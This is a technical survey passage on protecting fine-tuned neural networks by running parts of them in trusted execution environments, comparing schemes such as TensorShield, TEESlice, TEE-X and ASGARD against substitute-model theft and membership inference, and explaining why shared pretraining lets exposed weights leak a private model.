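Disguises tend to fail because the weights underneath are still the private ones. If exposed weights reveal a model because fine-tuning changed them, the owner has two other ways to repair partial shielding. One is to put more of the changed weights in the TEE, or to choose them more carefully. The other is to leave the exposed part exactly as it was in the public model and keep everything learned from private data in the TEE. Researchers have tried both against the substitute attack, and the results also test whether the changes from fine-tuning are what reveal the model.

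### Hiding a larger share

Zhang and colleagues repeated their 2023 attack while moving more and more of each network into the TEE. They worked back from the last layer, forward from the first, down from the largest weights, or through the layers at random. Each time, they looked for the smallest protected portion at which the substitute did no better than at the black-box baseline. They measured that portion as a share of the network's arithmetic, which can differ a lot from its share of the weights because a convolutional layer reuses each weight at many places in the image.

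The table shows the average share of the arithmetic that the TEE had to do. The three networks are AlexNet, ResNet-18 and VGG16, and the two further networks are ResNet-34 and VGG19. Each network was used with all four datasets.

| What the TEE hides first | To stop theft, three networks | To stop theft, two further networks | To stop membership inference, three networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last layers | 82% | 84% | 17% |
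| The first layers | 95% | 91% | 68% |
| The largest weights | 91% | 70% | 56% |
| Random layers | 95% | 99% | 42% |

At these levels, there is little reason to split the network between the TEE and a GPU. Zhang and colleagues put the TEE at about 30 times slower than a GPU, so a TEE that does 82% of the arithmetic takes 83% as long as one that does all of it, before counting the time to move data between the two. Stopping membership inference takes much less computation in the TEE, at least when layers are hidden starting from the output end, which supports DarkneTZ's choice of layers for its original purpose.

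The averages also mask large differences. When the TEE hid AlexNet's last layers first, it had to do 39% of the arithmetic on STL-10 but 100% on CIFAR-10. The network has the same layers in both cases, so an owner could not have predicted the difference from the architecture. An owner who reused the STL-10 setting for a CIFAR-10 model would expose 61% of the arithmetic, although according to the sweep none of it was safe to expose. The only way to find the right setting is to run the attack at many settings for every new model, and the answer then holds only for that attack.

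Some of the low figures are probably too low. AlexNet needed 39% on both STL-10 and UTKFace, where the attacks on SOTER and ShadowNet had also failed with AlexNet, so the attacker may have had trouble training AlexNet on those datasets. On UTKFace the black-box substitute had learned almost nothing, so any substitute whose training failed would match it. UTKFace accounts for five of the eight cases in which hiding the last layers worked at less than 100%. The 70% for the largest weights has a similar problem. ResNet-34's figures of 5% on UTKFace and 20% on CIFAR-10 lower it, and these are the two cases where hiding 1% of the weights had already seemed to defeat the attack.

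Other figures may be too high. The baseline was so weak that a substitute had to do very badly to match it. With a better black-box attacker as the baseline, the TEE could have hidden a smaller share. Zuo and colleagues' black-box attacker reached 75% accuracy, which may partly explain why SEAL needed to hide only about half of each partly encrypted layer. The sweep also used coarse steps. For the largest weights and for random layers, it jumped from 90% to 100%, so a result of 100% shows only that 90% was not enough.

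The exact percentages are therefore unreliable, but the general result fits the diagnosis. Fine-tuning had changed weights throughout these networks, and none of the four rules left a large part that was safe to expose on every dataset. On CIFAR-100, hiding from the output end required hiding 100% of all five networks.

### Choosing the weights by simulating the attack

None of the four rules takes account of what the attacker can download. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *TensorShield*, designed one that does. It scores each tensor, meaning one table of weights such as the filters of a single convolution. The score for tensor $k$ is

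$$I_k = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}\,\Delta w_i\right) \times \bigl(1 - \cos(f_{\text{vic}}, f_{\text{pub}})\bigr)$$

The first factor estimates how much the latest training updates $\Delta w_i$ to the tensor changed the training loss $L$. It averages over the tensor's $n$ weights so that the largest tensors don't score highest just because of their size. In the second factor, $f_{\text{vic}}$ and $f_{\text{pub}}$ are heat maps of the parts of an image that matter most in the victim model and in the public model at that tensor. If the maps match, both this factor and the score are close to zero. An attacker can then get an equivalent tensor from the public model, so there is little point in hiding the victim's.

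The owner then hides the highest-scoring tensors and simulates the attack, starting from the public model and using labels for at most 1% of the training data. Fully training a substitute for every choice of tensors would take too long, so Sun and colleagues compare the loss in the first few epochs with the loss over the same epochs when everything is hidden. This took 11 epochs on average instead of the usual 100. They hide more tensors until they expect the attack to end within one percentage point of the fully shielded result, then try to hide a smaller share of each tensor.

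TensorShield was tested on four image networks and four datasets. Substitute models were on average 1.03 times as accurate against it as against full shielding, and membership inference did no better. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, TensorShield hid about 8% of the weights. On a phone-class development board, that model took 0.12 seconds per image, compared with 0.30 seconds for a system that runs everything in the TEE. Across all the models, TensorShield was 4.3 times as fast as that system.

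TensorShield's protection from hiding 8% of the weights doesn't contradict the sweep in which the TEE had to do 82% to 95% of the arithmetic, because the sweep tested only four simple rules and TensorShield uses a different one. The two studies agree on the rules they both tested. Sun and colleagues hid the last four layers of ResNet-18, which contain over 85% of its weights, and the attack on CIFAR-100 still worked. They also found that the right number of layers to hide varied between datasets.

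Hiding 8% of the weights may protect a model better than hiding 85%. TensorShield hides tensors scattered through the network, so the attacker's copy has public tensors at several depths. Each passes its errors on to the victim's fine-tuned tensors, which were adjusted to different inputs. Hiding only the last layers leaves the exposed ones working exactly as they did in the victim.

But the result is weak evidence that the other 92% of the weights are harmless to expose. The method keeps hiding more tensors until a simulated attack's success falls to roughly the black-box level, and Sun and colleagues then evaluated it with the same kind of attack, so the stopping rule was designed to produce a ratio close to 1. They also took their training settings, including the high initial learning rate, from the attack code that Zhang and colleagues had used. An attacker who held the exposed weights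 fixed and trained only the missing ones, or who trained more gently, might get much more out of the exposed weights, but Sun and colleagues don't report such an attack. Their ResNet-18 victim for CIFAR-100 also had only 60.72% accuracy, compared with 79.94% for the one in the 2023 tests, so an attacker had less to steal.

Larger images create a separate problem. On STL-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, the TEE is too slow for the critical tensors, so TensorShield disguises them and runs them on the GPU. Their protection then depends on the disguise, and attackers have broken many disguises of this sort. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, TensorShield avoids this problem by keeping the critical tensors in the TEE.

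### Training only the hidden part

Zhang and colleagues argue that the schemes they attacked leak because the owner trains the whole model on private data before deciding what to hide. Their own design, TEESlice, reverses this order. The owner freezes a public model as the backbone, adds small extra layers called slices, and trains only the slices on the private data. Each slice takes the output of one backbone layer and feeds into a later one. The owner prunes the least important slices for as long as the model stays accurate enough. On the device, the TEE runs the slices and the backbone's non-linear steps, while the GPU runs the rest of the backbone.

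Each exposed weight in this design has the same value as in the public file, so $\theta_{\text{vic}}$ and $\theta_{\text{pub}}$ are equal at those weights in the formula for the attacker's starting point. Copying them gives the attacker nothing beyond what the public download provides. If the diagnosis is right, the substitute attack should do no better than a black-box attack.

Exposing only public weights kept the substitutes' accuracy close to the black-box level. Over the 12 main cases, it averaged 1.23 times that level, compared with 3.76 to 4.03 times for DarkneTZ, Serdab, Magnitude and SOTER. In the extended results that Li and colleagues published in 2024, the ratio over 20 cases was 1.32. Membership inference was right half the time in every case, which is no better than guessing.

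A ratio above 1 does not look like a leak here, and the exposed weights contain no private training. On CIFAR-100, the attack did worse than the baseline on four of the five networks, while on STL-10 it did better on all five. The attacker's substitute also has a different architecture from the baseline model because it includes slices. A difference of this size could easily come from training, given how unstable the baseline is.

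Zhang and colleagues also varied what the attacker knew about the architecture. In the main test, the attacker knew the backbone and the layout of the slices, though not the slices' weights. Another attacker knew only the backbone. A third knew the architecture that the owner would have used without TEESlice, which Zhang and colleagues consider unrealistic. These are the averages of the published accuracies over the 20 cases:

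| What the attacker knows | Mean accuracy of the substitute |
|---|---|
| Backbone and layout of the slices | 29.4% |
| Backbone only | 31.5% |
| Architecture of the original model | 29.3% |
| Black-box baseline | 23.8% |

Knowing the layout of the slices did not help. On CIFAR-100, the attacker who ignored the slices did better on all five networks. A careful attacker would try all three approaches and keep the best result for each case, for an average of 33.4%. Against the four schemes with gaps, the average ranged from 72% to 80%.

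Results were similar with larger query budgets. Zhang and colleagues attacked both TEESlice and a fully shielded model with 12 budgets, from 50 to 30,000 labels, and found no significant difference in the substitutes' accuracy ($p = 0.81$). This does not prove that the accuracies are equal, and the test could miss a small leak, but the result is what one would expect from the design.

### What TEESlice costs in accuracy and speed

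Freezing the backbone risked a large loss of accuracy. An earlier system, eNNclave, also exposed only public weights, but it limited private training to the last layers. When Zhang and colleagues tested a version with only the last layer in the TEE, accuracy fell by 34% on average.

In these tests, eNNclave and DarkneTZ both hid the last layer. DarkneTZ's exposed layers were fine-tuned on private data, so the model was accurate, but an attacker could copy most of its ability. eNNclave's exposed layers were public, so they revealed nothing, but the model was much less accurate. Much of the benefit of fine-tuning evidently comes from the earlier layers. TEESlice keeps most of that benefit by putting private slices alongside layers throughout the network.

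Excluding AlexNet, TEESlice's models were on average 0.34% less accurate than the originals. AlexNet's accuracy rose in most cases, because its replacement used the more capable ResNet-18 as a backbone. The largest loss was for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, where accuracy fell from 79.94% to 76.79%, more than the 1% tolerance Zhang and colleagues had set for pruning.

TEESlice put an average of 4.95% of the arithmetic in the TEE over the 12 main cases, but it is slower than that figure suggests. On a desktop computer with Intel SGX and a GPU, it classified 41 to 86 images per second, depending on the network and dataset. The same computer classified 1.6 to 7.7 images per second with the whole model in the TEE, and 103 to 495 with the whole model unprotected on the GPU. On average, TEESlice was about 18 times as fast as full shielding, but in the worst case, with AlexNet, it was 12 times slower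 than no protection. The backbone's work on the GPU took less than 3% of the running time. The slices took 40%, moving data took 36%, and the non-linear steps in the TEE took 21%.

### Language models

The conference paper included one small test on BART, a language model from 2019, with three text-classification tasks.

| Task | Nothing hidden | TEESlice | Everything hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 92.55% | 50.92% | 50.92% |
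| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 85.05% | 68.64% | 68.87% |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 66.79% | 46.93% | 48.38% |

These results are less informative than they look. In the standard SST-2 validation set, 50.92% of the reviews are positive, so both substitutes probably answered "positive" every time. In MRPC, about 68% of the pairs mean the same thing. If the black-box attacker has learned nothing, matching it is easy, and the test can't detect a small leak.

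For larger language models, Li and colleagues combined the idea with LoRA, using the small additions that LoRA trains as the slices held in the TEE. They found that this gave the same level of protection as shielding the whole model. LoRA alone does not protect a model. If the owner merges the additions into the public weights, as is common before release, the exposed weights again contain the results of private training.

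*AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes putting all the LoRA additions in the TEE as a common defence that is slow because the TEE and the rest of the device must exchange data so often. Its framework hides only selected additions and prunes those. Substitutes made against it had about 39% accuracy, the same as with full shielding, and latency was two to three times lower than with earlier partial schemes. But if the additions left outside the TEE also learned from private data, this result is harder to trust than TEESlice's, because it again depends on whether the attack used in the tests was strong enough.

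### The problem with one-time pads

TEESlice hides the slices' weights, but the slices exchange values with a backbone that runs unprotected. An attacker who recorded a slice's inputs and outputs could train a replacement for it, so TEESlice has to hide these values too.

It uses a one-time pad, a method that Slalom had already applied to neural networks. The TEE converts the values $h$ to whole numbers and adds a list of random numbers $r$, the pad. The GPU runs its layer $g$ on the sum, and the TEE subtracts the pad's contribution:

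$$g(h + r) - g(r) = g(h)$$

This works because the layers on the GPU are linear. The real calculation uses arithmetic modulo a large prime, so that the sum reveals nothing about $h$. But someone has to compute $g(r)$ in advance, which takes as much work as running the layer. The device also needs a new pad for every input, since reusing one would leak information about $h$.

Several of the paper's reviewers doubted that this was secure and practical. They worried that a TEE in heavy use would run out of pads, adding overhead that the evaluation had not counted. They accepted the paper partly because earlier systems had used the same technique and nobody had decisively shown it to be insecure or impractical. Zhang and colleagues replied that the encryption is provably secure if no pad is ever used twice, and that the owner could send a batch of pads at the start and another when fewer than,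 say, 5% were left.

The answer on security is convincing, but the one on practicality only moves the work elsewhere. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, ResNet-18's convolutional layers produce about 2.5 million numbers. At four bytes each, the values of $g(r)$ for one photograph take up about 10 MB. A device that downloads them needs a connection to the owner's server, and sending the photograph there instead would transfer far less data. The TEE could also compute $g(r)$ while the device is idle, but this takes about as much arithmetic per photograph as running the whole backbone in the TEE. The measured speeds apply only while the device has unused pads.

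Reusing pads would save the owner work, but it would put the slices at risk even though the backbone reveals nothing. Attackers have already exploited reused noise in other schemes for language models.

### Shielding the whole model after all

All these designs exist because full shielding is slow, but recent systems have made it faster. TEE-X, which Wilson and colleagues published in August 2026, runs a whole vision transformer, a type of image model, inside Arm's TrustZone. To save time, it replaces most of the large weight tables with products of two narrow ones and stores the remaining numbers with less precision. Layers whose weights matter more for accuracy get wider tables. TEE-X also uses vectorization, which means processor instructions that handle four numbers at once.

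These are the results for DeiT-Small, a model of 83 MB, on CIFAR-10:

| Where and how the model runs | Time per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPU, unprotected | 1.02 s | 97.29% |
| TEE, original model | 4.43 s | 97.29% |
| TEE, vectorized only | 1.80 s | 97.29% |
| TEE, compressed only | 1.77 s | 96.48% |
| TEE, both (TEE-X) | 1.08 s | 96.48% |

The compressed model is 3.5 MB and uses about 22 MB of memory while running, so it can fit in a small TEE. Accuracy drops more on ImageNet, from 79.72% to 76.44%. With the same vectorization, the faster of the two partial-shielding methods that Wilson and colleagues tested took 1.46 seconds. Full shielding was therefore faster than splitting the model on this device, but only with compression.

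The comparison with the GPU is less impressive than it seems, because the GPU was less than twice as fast as a single processor core in the TEE, which took 1.80 seconds to run the uncompressed model with vectorization. A well-used GPU should be much faster than that, and it would also benefit from running the compressed model. The fourfold speedup inside the TEE, from 4.43 to 1.08 seconds, is a more reliable result, with an accuracy loss of less than one point on an easy dataset.

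*ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) instead brings the accelerator into the protected area. It runs the model in a virtual machine that a small trusted program, the hypervisor, isolates from the phone's operating system. The hypervisor gives this virtual machine direct access to the chip's neural processor, so the model needs no compression or disguise, and its intermediate values can stay in the protected area while the accelerator processes them. ASGARD runs on an existing Arm chip without changes to the manufacturer's software, whereas an earlier design that shared the accelerator had to modify the most privileged software on the device.

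Moon and colleagues report almost no slowdown. The main remaining delay came from interruptions, when the neural processor reached an operation it couldn't handle and control had to return to the ordinary operating system. They planned the work to avoid these interruptions, reducing them from 13 to 2 for one object-detection model, which then ran 1.36% faster than the unprotected version.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) are working on the same problem for language models on phones. Their design protects the model with TrustZone and lets protected and ordinary software take turns on the neural processor.

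Partial shielding offers little to an owner who can use a system like these. The attacker sees no private weights to copy into a substitute, the owner can fine-tune the whole model freely, and nobody has to work out which layers are safe to expose. ASGARD requires a neural processor whose memory access the hypervisor can control, and it protects against an attacker who has taken over the operating system but not one who tampers with the hardware. Papers on partial shielding usually exclude physical attacks too, so this second limit is not a reason to prefer a partial scheme. A partial scheme makes more sense on an older or simpler device, where the accelerator cannot be protected and the model loses too much accuracy when compressed to fit the TEE.

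## Why shared pretraining and standard architectures weaken partial shielding

The attacks on missing layers and the attacks on disguised weights both work because a fine-tuned model is a public model plus a change. In the notation used earlier for the substitute's starting point,

$$\theta_{\text{vic}} = \theta_{\text{pub}} + \delta$$

where $\delta$ lists how far fine-tuning moved each weight. The attacker downloads $\theta_{\text{pub}}$, and gets the exposed part of $\delta$ by subtracting the public weights from the ones on the device. The attacker lacks only $m \odot \delta$, the change to the hidden weights.

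Suppose a model has just two weights, with public values (1.00, 0.50), and fine-tuning moves them to (1.05, 0.46). Then $\delta$ is (0.05, −0.04). Its length is 0.064, while the public weights have length 1.118, so the relative weight change, as *Reuse or Relearn?* (2026) defines it, is

$$\frac{\lVert \delta \rVert}{\lVert \theta_{\text{pub}} \rVert} = \frac{0.064}{1.118} \approx 6\%$$

The public and private weights point in almost the same direction (a cosine of 0.999). An attacker without the public model might guess (0.50, −1.00), which has about the right length but is nearly perpendicular to the private weights (a cosine of 0.05) and 24 times as far from them as the public weights are. Random guesses are almost always nearly perpendicular when a model has thousands of weights. If the TEE hides only the second weight, an attacker with the public model starts from (1.05, 0.50) and is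 wrong by 0.04.

The cases in the earlier sections differ in which parts of the sum the attacker can read.

| Case | Exposed weights | What fills the hidden part | Example result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random filling | Public plus change | Random numbers | LeNet-5 without its last layer regained its accuracy with about 500 images |
| Public filling | Public plus change | Public weights | 79.28% against SOTER, for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 |
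| Disguised weights | Public plus change, disguised | Little or nothing to fill | ArrowMatch averaged 87% to 89% |
| TEESlice | Public only | Untrained slices | 1.23 times the black-box accuracy |

Closeness to the public weights cannot be the whole explanation, because the black-box attacker also starts from them, yet it reached only 15.41% on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-100. A full explanation must also cover why a copy with most of $\delta$ in place works so much better than a copy with none of it, and why the public weights substitute well for the rest.

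### How far fine-tuning moves the weights

The 6% in the example is realistic for supervised fine-tuning, meaning training on inputs paired with correct answers, but the range is wide. In *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026), a study of a multilingual model, the released weights had length 1427.2 and fine-tuning moved them by 6.34, or 0.4%. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) compared base language models with the instruction-following versions their developers made from them. The relative change was below 5% in six of eight families, with 0.6% for one Mistral model and 11% to 16% for the Llama 3.2 models. Qwen models with under a billion weights changed three to four times as much as those with three billion or more, which matters because phones and cameras usually run small models.

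The kind of training also affects how much a model's weights change. *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning changed the weights of released models by about 10%. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, changed them by only 0.01% to 0.1%.

A small change in weights can still greatly alter a model's outputs. In the same study, supervised fine-tuning altered outputs about 5 times as much as a random change of the same size, and DPO altered them 400 to 23,000 times as much. A public model can therefore have weights very close to a private model's and still behave quite differently, which fits the poor results of the black-box attacker. An owner also cannot judge how much protection a hidden part provides by measuring how far its weights moved.

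### Features that many tasks share

Public layers can stand in for private ones partly because different tasks need many of the same features. In another experiment, Yosinski and colleagues copied the first few layers of a network trained on half of ImageNet's categories into a network for the other half, froze them, and trained the rest. The first two layers transferred almost perfectly, and the third lost a little accuracy. Layers four to seven lost more, partly because their features were specific to the original task and partly because the frozen layers no longer fit well with the layers above them.

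The loss also depended on how different the tasks were. When the researchers split the categories at random, so that both halves had cats, dogs and vehicles, copying all seven layers lowered accuracy by about 8 percentage points. When one half had only man-made things and the other only natural ones, copying them lowered it by 25 points. Random filters did much worse than filters copied from either kind of split. With three or more random layers, the network did little better than guessing, although better training settings might have helped.

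These results fit the attack on Serdab, which hides the first four layers, where public weights should be most useful. The comparison isn't exact, because Yosinski and colleagues trained new later layers on top of the copied ones, using hundreds of thousands of photographs. The attacker's later layers were already trained to work with the private early layers, and the attacker has only a few hundred labels to correct the mismatch with the public ones. The attack can work only if that mismatch is small from the start.

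### A shared low-loss region

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, found a reason to expect this. They trained pairs of networks on the same task, starting either from ImageNet weights or from random ones, and then blended the two networks in each pair:

$$\Theta_\lambda = (1 - \lambda)\,\Theta_1 + \lambda\,\Theta_2$$

As $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1, the blend moves in a straight line from the first network to the second. Averaging the weights of two good networks usually gives a bad one, and the loss did rise along the line for pairs with random starts, even when both networks had the same random start. For pairs that started from ImageNet weights, the loss generally did not rise this way, and some blends did slightly better than either network. For ordinary photographs, the region around such a pair had an average error rate of 21.1%,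 and error rates within it differed from that average by less than 0.4 percentage points on average.

They also measured the distances between the networks:

| Task | Two fine-tuned networks | Two networks from random starts | Fine-tuned network and public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 193 | 815 | 165 |
| Clip art | 178 | 822 | 157 |
| Quick sketches | 219 | 777 | 195 |
| Chest X-rays | 200 | 255 | 237 |

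Fine-tuned networks were also similar in what they computed. On chest X-rays, two of them scored 0.82 on CKA, the similarity measure, after the first of the network's four main stages, compared with 0.01 for two networks that started from random weights. Fine-tuned networks also made many of the same mistakes. If that holds for a substitute filled with public weights, its errors should tend to match the victim's, which would help an attacker who wants fidelity or transferable adversarial examples.

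The attack, however, starts with each weight copied from one model or the other, rather than from a blend. In the two-weight example, the halfway blend (1.025, 0.48) lies on the line between the public and private models, while an attacker who lacks the second weight starts from (1.05, 0.50), a corner of the rectangle whose diagonal is that line. Neyshabur and colleagues found low loss along lines between fine-tuned models, which makes low loss at the corner plausible but doesn't establish it.

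### Returning layers to their starting weights

Experiments that reset whole layers resemble the attack more closely. *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (Zhang, Bengio and Singer, 2019) measures a trained network's error after replacing one layer at a time, without retraining. The replaced layer receives either the exact values it had before training or new random values.

In a small, fully connected network trained to read handwritten digits, replacing any layer's weights with new random values reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. Resetting a layer to the values it had before training did little harm, except in the first layer. VGG networks showed a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, with several sensitive layers near the input and robust ones near the output.

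The results for ResNets, averaged over most of their blocks, show how little a single reset can cost:

| Network and dataset | Error of the trained network | Average error with one block reset |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 8.40% | 9.77% |
| ResNet-152, CIFAR-10 | 8.54% | 8.74% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 34.74% | 38.54% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 31.74% | 32.42% |

But the ResNet blocks that could be reset to their old values without badly hurting accuracy could also be given new random ones. Zhang, Bengio and Singer suggest that skip connections explain this. A block with input $x$ outputs $x + F(x)$, where $F$ is the part with weights, so most of the signal gets through even if $F$ is useless. Smaller ResNets were less robust to these changes on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

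This makes the 2023 tests harder to interpret, because they included ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 but never tried random weights in place of the hidden ones. When SOTER happened to hide a tolerant block, random weights might have worked nearly as well as public ones. The public weights probably mattered more in VGG and AlexNet, because those networks have no skip connections.

An attacker would not have the old values from the 2019 experiments, which were random, but would have those of a fine-tuned network, which are the public weights. Neyshabur and colleagues tested this case on a fine-tuned chest X-ray network by resetting one part at a time to its ImageNet values. The results were similar, except that the network needed its trained last layer. They also found that parts nearer the output were generally more sensitive to resetting. Both findings support the earlier explanation of the DarkneTZ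 results, that a public model has no useful replacement for the victim's classifier.

Layers that tolerate a reset one at a time often fail when reset together. Zhang, Bengio and Singer could reset up to about half of the layers at once, but only by choosing them carefully, for example every other layer. SOTER hides several layers and Magnitude hides weights in many layers, so a substitute may perform poorly at first and need training on the labels to improve.

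### Corrections that need few numbers

A few hundred labels may be enough for that repair because useful corrections to a pretrained model can be very simple. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, replaced ordinary fine-tuning with

$$\theta = \theta_{\text{pub}} + P(z)$$

where $z$ is a short list of numbers and $P$ is a fixed random rule that spreads them over all the weights. They trained only $z$, and looked for the shortest list that reached 90% of the score from full fine-tuning.

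RoBERTa-Large, a language model with 355 million weights, needed 207 numbers for MRPC, the sentence-pair test used on TEESlice, and 774 for a similar test with pairs of questions. The smaller BERT-Base needed 1,608 and 8,030 on the same two tests. The number fell steadily with longer pretraining, and larger models generally needed fewer.

The 90% threshold is lenient. In *LoRA* (2021), full fine-tuning of RoBERTa-Large scored 90.9% on MRPC, a paraphrase test, so the threshold would be about 82%. Always answering "same" scores about 68%. The LoRA results are stronger evidence because they match full fine-tuning. Training 4.7 million numbers instead of GPT-3's 175 billion weights gave 91.7% on MNLI, a language-understanding test, compared with 89.5% for full fine-tuning. On a test of writing database queries, LoRA scored 73.4% and full fine-tuning 73.8%. Adding the product of one column and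 one row of numbers to each adapted weight matrix was often enough.

The attacker therefore doesn't have to recover the hidden part of $\delta$ exactly. Any correction that produces the same answers is enough, and a good one may take few numbers to specify.

This helps a black-box attacker as well, so it cannot explain why exposed weights are so valuable. The two attackers differ in how much they have left to correct. MRPC has about 3,700 training examples, so the 1% cap allows 36 yes-or-no labels. Those 36 bits are far too few to set 207 numbers with any precision. An attacker who already has most of $\delta$ needs a smaller correction, which only has to be roughly right. With 500 labels and 100 categories, the limit is less severe.

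### Weights that reinforcement learning leaves alone

Developers now train many language models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of supplying examples to copy. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public models before and after this stage, counting DPO as reinforcement learning. This stage left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15%.

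They treated a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001, so a weight of 0.001 could change by 1% without counting as changed. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) used a test better suited to how computers store these numbers and found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning.

Many of the "unchanged" weights did change during training, but rounding erased the change. Language models usually store weights in a 16-bit format called bf16, which cannot record a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight, as *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) found that only 0.54% of the 32-bit weights kept by the training software were the same after an update.

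An attacker needs to match only the rounded weights, because those are what the device holds. If the owner produced the victim from a public model by reinforcement learning alone and stored it in bf16, the public weights would exactly match about 36% to 92% of the hidden weights. No published attack on partial shielding seems to have used such a victim. The high ratios for DPO also suggest that the few weights that changed could be responsible for most of the new behaviour.

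Mukherjee and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed nearly every table of weights, and that the changes had on average more than 99% of the highest possible rank. Roughly, this means that no small set of patterns could reproduce a table's change exactly. The LoRA results therefore show only that a simple change would have been enough, not that fine-tuning itself makes simple changes.

In an extreme example, *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train just 13 numbers, or 26 bytes, and a Qwen2.5 model with about 8 billion weights reached 91% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well. If a private model differed from its public ancestor only in this way, an attacker who knew how the numbers entered the model would only need to find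 those 13 numbers.

### What a standard architecture adds

When the victim uses a published architecture, every public layer has the same shape as the private layer it replaces, so the attacker can copy it in directly. An unusual architecture would make the shared weights hard to use. For example, if a public layer had 256 outputs and the next private layer took 300 inputs, the attacker would need an extra layer to convert between them and would have to train it on the same few labels.

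Matching shapes don't make two layers interchangeable, because the units in a layer can come in any order. A layer with 512 units has 512 × 511 × 510 × … × 1 equivalent orders, and two independently trained networks will almost never end up with the same one, so a layer copied from one to the other would send useful values to the wrong places.

Fine-tuning avoids this problem because it starts with the public model's order and changes each unit only slightly. Zheng and colleagues, who designed MirageNet, compared convolution filters in public and private networks and found that filters in the same position were the most similar. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) similarly reports that fine-tuning barely changed which neurons were active in the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Phi-3.5 families, and that matching regions of the original and fine-tuned models had similar functions.

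The attacker who fills a gap therefore has nothing to rearrange. The same preserved order is what let ArrowMatch undo shuffling.

The architecture helps an attacker much less without shared pretraining. Neyshabur and colleagues trained pairs of networks with the same architecture from identical random weights, so their units began in the same order, but a barrier still formed between them during training. An attacker who knows the victim is a ResNet-18 but has the wrong public weights gets the right shapes for the hidden weights and probably little else.

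### Does private information spread through the whole model?

Zhang and colleagues object to training a model before dividing it because private information "may likely pervade the entire model" by then. Li and colleagues repeat the argument in the same cautious words. Elsewhere, the 2023 paper makes the firmer claim that all the weights contain private information because training has updated all of them.

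Supervised fine-tuning changes nearly every weight in most parts of a model. In *Altair-Nidhogg*, only 2% to 7% of the weights in the sampled layers and the output part stayed identical after fine-tuning. In the embedding table, which turns words into numbers, 81% stayed identical, probably because the fine-tuning data did not include most of the vocabulary. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* compared the base and instruction-following versions of two models and found that only 2 of 339 weight tables were identical in Qwen2.5-7B and none of 291 in Llama 3.1-8B. Reinforcement learning also changes nearly every table, but it changes fewer of the stored weights.

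Fine-tuning changes almost all of the weights, but some changes are more useful to an attacker than others, and their value depends on the attack. In the resetting experiments, training had changed some layers that the network hardly needed, and how far a layer had moved was a poor guide to its importance. TensorShield reduced its simulated attack to about the black-box level by hiding roughly 8% of ResNet-18's weights. Stopping membership inference took much less shielding than stopping model theft.

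Exposed weights weaken the shielding if they depend on private data, regardless of whether the owner trains or divides the model first. Dividing first is one way to keep them independent of that data. An owner could instead train first and then hide every weight whose stored value differs from the public one. This would mean hiding nearly all the weights after supervised fine-tuning, and roughly 8% to 64% of them after reinforcement learning, by the stricter count. The exposed weights would then match the public download, though the choice of hidden positions would still reveal some information. The hidden weights would be scattered through nearly every table, which could make the split slow, and nobody seems to have tried this approach.

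TEESlice is the best evidence for the argument, because the attack gained almost nothing from a backbone with no private training. But TEESlice's victim models also had a different architecture from the models in the other tests, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of private training.

### When the attack should weaken

If this explanation is right, the attack should work less well when the public weights reveal less about the hidden ones. Researchers have tested this directly for new layers, but have mostly relied on argument for the other cases.

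If an owner pretrains from a private random start, the attacker has no matching public model. Neyshabur and colleagues' networks trained from random starts were at a distance of 598 to 812 from the public ImageNet model, compared with 157 to 237 for the fine-tuned ones. No one appears to have tested filling in the hidden part of such a network with public weights. The attacker could still fill it with random numbers, which was enough for the last layer of LeNet-5. Private pretraining should therefore protect long or early hidden sections better than short ones at the end.

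The evidence on long further training is only indirect. *What a Weight Update Buys* found that a stretch of pretraining moved the weights by about a third of their length. If such a change is perpendicular to the original weights, the cosine between old and new is still about 0.95, far higher than for unrelated weights. An attacker could therefore probably still use the public model to undo a shuffle, even if the public layers had become poor replacements for the private ones. Neyshabur and colleagues found that early checkpoints from pretraining lay outside the low-loss region of the finished model, so long training can carry a model out of the region where it started. But the influence of a pretrained start can last. In Yosinski and colleagues' experiments, networks that started with copied layers were still 1.6 percentage points more accurate, on average, after 450,000 steps of further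 training.

Zhang and colleagues tested two designs that hide new layers with no public counterpart. Hiding them stopped the attack on TEESlice, which adds new slices to a public backbone, but not on DarkneTZ, which puts a new classifier on top of exposed fine-tuned layers. Hiding a layer without a public counterpart is therefore not enough if the exposed layers already do most of the private task.

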